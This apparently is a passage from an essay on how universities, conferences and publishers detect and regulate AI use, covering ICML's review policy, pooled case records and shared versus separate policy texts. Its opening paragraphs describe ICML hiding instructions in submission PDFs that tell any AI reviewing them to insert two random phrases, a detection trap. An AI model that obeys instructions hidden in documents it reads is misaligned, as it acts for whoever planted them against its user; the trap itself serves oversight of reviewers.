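*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organizers checked for AI use without detectors. They put instructions in the PDF of every submission, invisible to a human reader, telling any AI system to include two specific phrases in its review. They drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A review containing both phrases was therefore strong evidence that the reviewer had given the paper to a language model.

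The organizers' trap caught 795 reviews, about 1 per cent of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each case. The organizers removed the reviews and rejected 497 papers that these reviewers had submitted to the conference. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap catches only careless use, such as pasting in a model's output unread, and that reviewers can get round it once they know about it.

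In The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences' use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), one critic called the hidden prompts a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers for wider failings in peer review. Nihar Shah, who helped run the method at ICML, replied that it was viable and that researchers overwhelmingly supported it. A hidden prompt proves that a reviewer did something specific they had promised not to do, which a score for writing style cannot. But it could not have enforced ICML's permissive rule, which let reviewers give a paper to a language model to help them understand it.

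Universities can also look for evidence outside the finished text. Ansari found that 21 of the 55 policy documents mentioned oral examination or checks on how the student had worked, such as drafts. These checks need staff time, and many teachers have had no guidance on AI. Detection has become cheap. Desai and colleagues estimate that running 1,000 documents through OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $27 at list prices. Talking with each student the software flags is more expensive, and a university cannot skip it.

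### Nobody pools the cases

A single university sees too few cases to learn how often its methods go wrong. If institutions pooled anonymous records of what raised suspicion, what the student or author said and how the case ended, they could compare detector results with those outcomes and see which rules caused the most confusion. No such pool for AI-use cases appears to exist. Illingworth points out that British universities expect students to be open about their AI use but do not have to be open about how they detect it.

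In publishing, the Retraction Watch database lists retracted papers and PubPeer collects readers' criticisms, but both deal mainly with work that is already public. If a journal rejects a manuscript for invented references, the author can send it to another journal, whose editors may not know about the rejection.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a network through which institutions would share concerns, coordinate investigations and trace citations of problem papers. They also rate journals from level 0, with no AI rules, to level 4, with shared monitoring and learning across institutions. None of the 11 journals they rated scored above level 2. They tested the scale on the same journals they used to develop it, but the journals' lack of shared monitoring does not depend on the scoring.

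Pooling names would carry a serious risk, because one mistaken accusation could follow a student or author everywhere. Ghostty's shared list of blocked contributors already carries this risk. Pooling only methods and anonymous outcomes would avoid most of the risk. Shah said he had shared ICML's method, a small step in that direction.

### Whether shared rules hide shared gaps

When institutions copy the same text, they also copy its omissions. If they write their rules separately, at least one may cover the missing subject and show the others what they overlooked. Suppose each of ten publishers has a 70 per cent chance of overlooking a problem. If they write independently, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 per cent. If nine of them copy the tenth, the chance is 70 per cent.

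On average, though, three of the ten publishers cover the problem in either case. Writing rules separately makes it much more likely that at least one publisher has a good clause, but authors at the others benefit only if their publishers notice and adopt it.

*AI Disclosure Without Protection* (Li, 2026) compares 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and editorial bodies, including Elsevier, Springer Nature, Wiley, COPE and NeurIPS. All ten shared the core rule on authorship and responsibility. Nine also required some disclosure, and the tenth, the AI ethics conference AIES, banned AI-generated text.

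None of the ten told reviewers how to weigh an author's disclosure, and none offered an appeal to authors who thought that disclosing had counted against them. Only Wiley stated that AI use in preparing a manuscript is not grounds for rejection. Li cites an experiment in which readers rated writing lower on average when they learned that AI had helped with it. Authors therefore take a risk by disclosing, which may be one reason He and Bu found only 76 disclosures.

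The ten organizations seem to have overlooked the same problem because they all approached AI as something to regulate in authors. Copying alone does not explain the omission, since they disagreed about when and where authors should disclose AI use and whether reviewers may use AI. Similarly, most of the Australian universities left AI-assisted source searches unsettled, even though they wrote their own documents.

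Wiley's different wording exposed the gap, as the argument for variety predicts. But none of the other nine had a similar clause when Li checked the policies in April 2026. Wiley also put its assurance in its author guidelines, where reviewers may never see it. Variety helps even less when the rules are hidden. Britain has no model AI policy for universities, and Illingworth suggests that universities work separately partly because they cannot easily see one another's rules.

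Supporters of a common text can reply that one amendment fixes it for everyone. If COPE advised reviewers not to mark a paper down for disclosing AI use, every journal that defers to COPE's current position would gain that safeguard at once. Without a common text, nine organizations would each have to notice the problem and rewrite their own rules.

The reply works for institutions that refer to the shared text, but not for those that copied it. A journal that pasted in an old version keeps the old omission until somebody edits the page, and a state that adapted TeachAI's toolkit in 2023 does not receive its later revisions. Abulibdeh and colleagues found no AI policy at two Brazilian journals in their sample, which seemed to rely on ICMJE's general guidance. These journals rank at the bottom of the readiness scale, but an improvement by ICMJE might reach them sooner than it would reach a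 journal with its own carefully written copy, if their authors knew where to look.

Someone also has to find the faults in a central text, and without pooled cases its editors would learn of them only through complaints or by chance. A central text spreads mistakes as easily as corrections, as Springer Nature's conflicting answers about where to declare AI use show.
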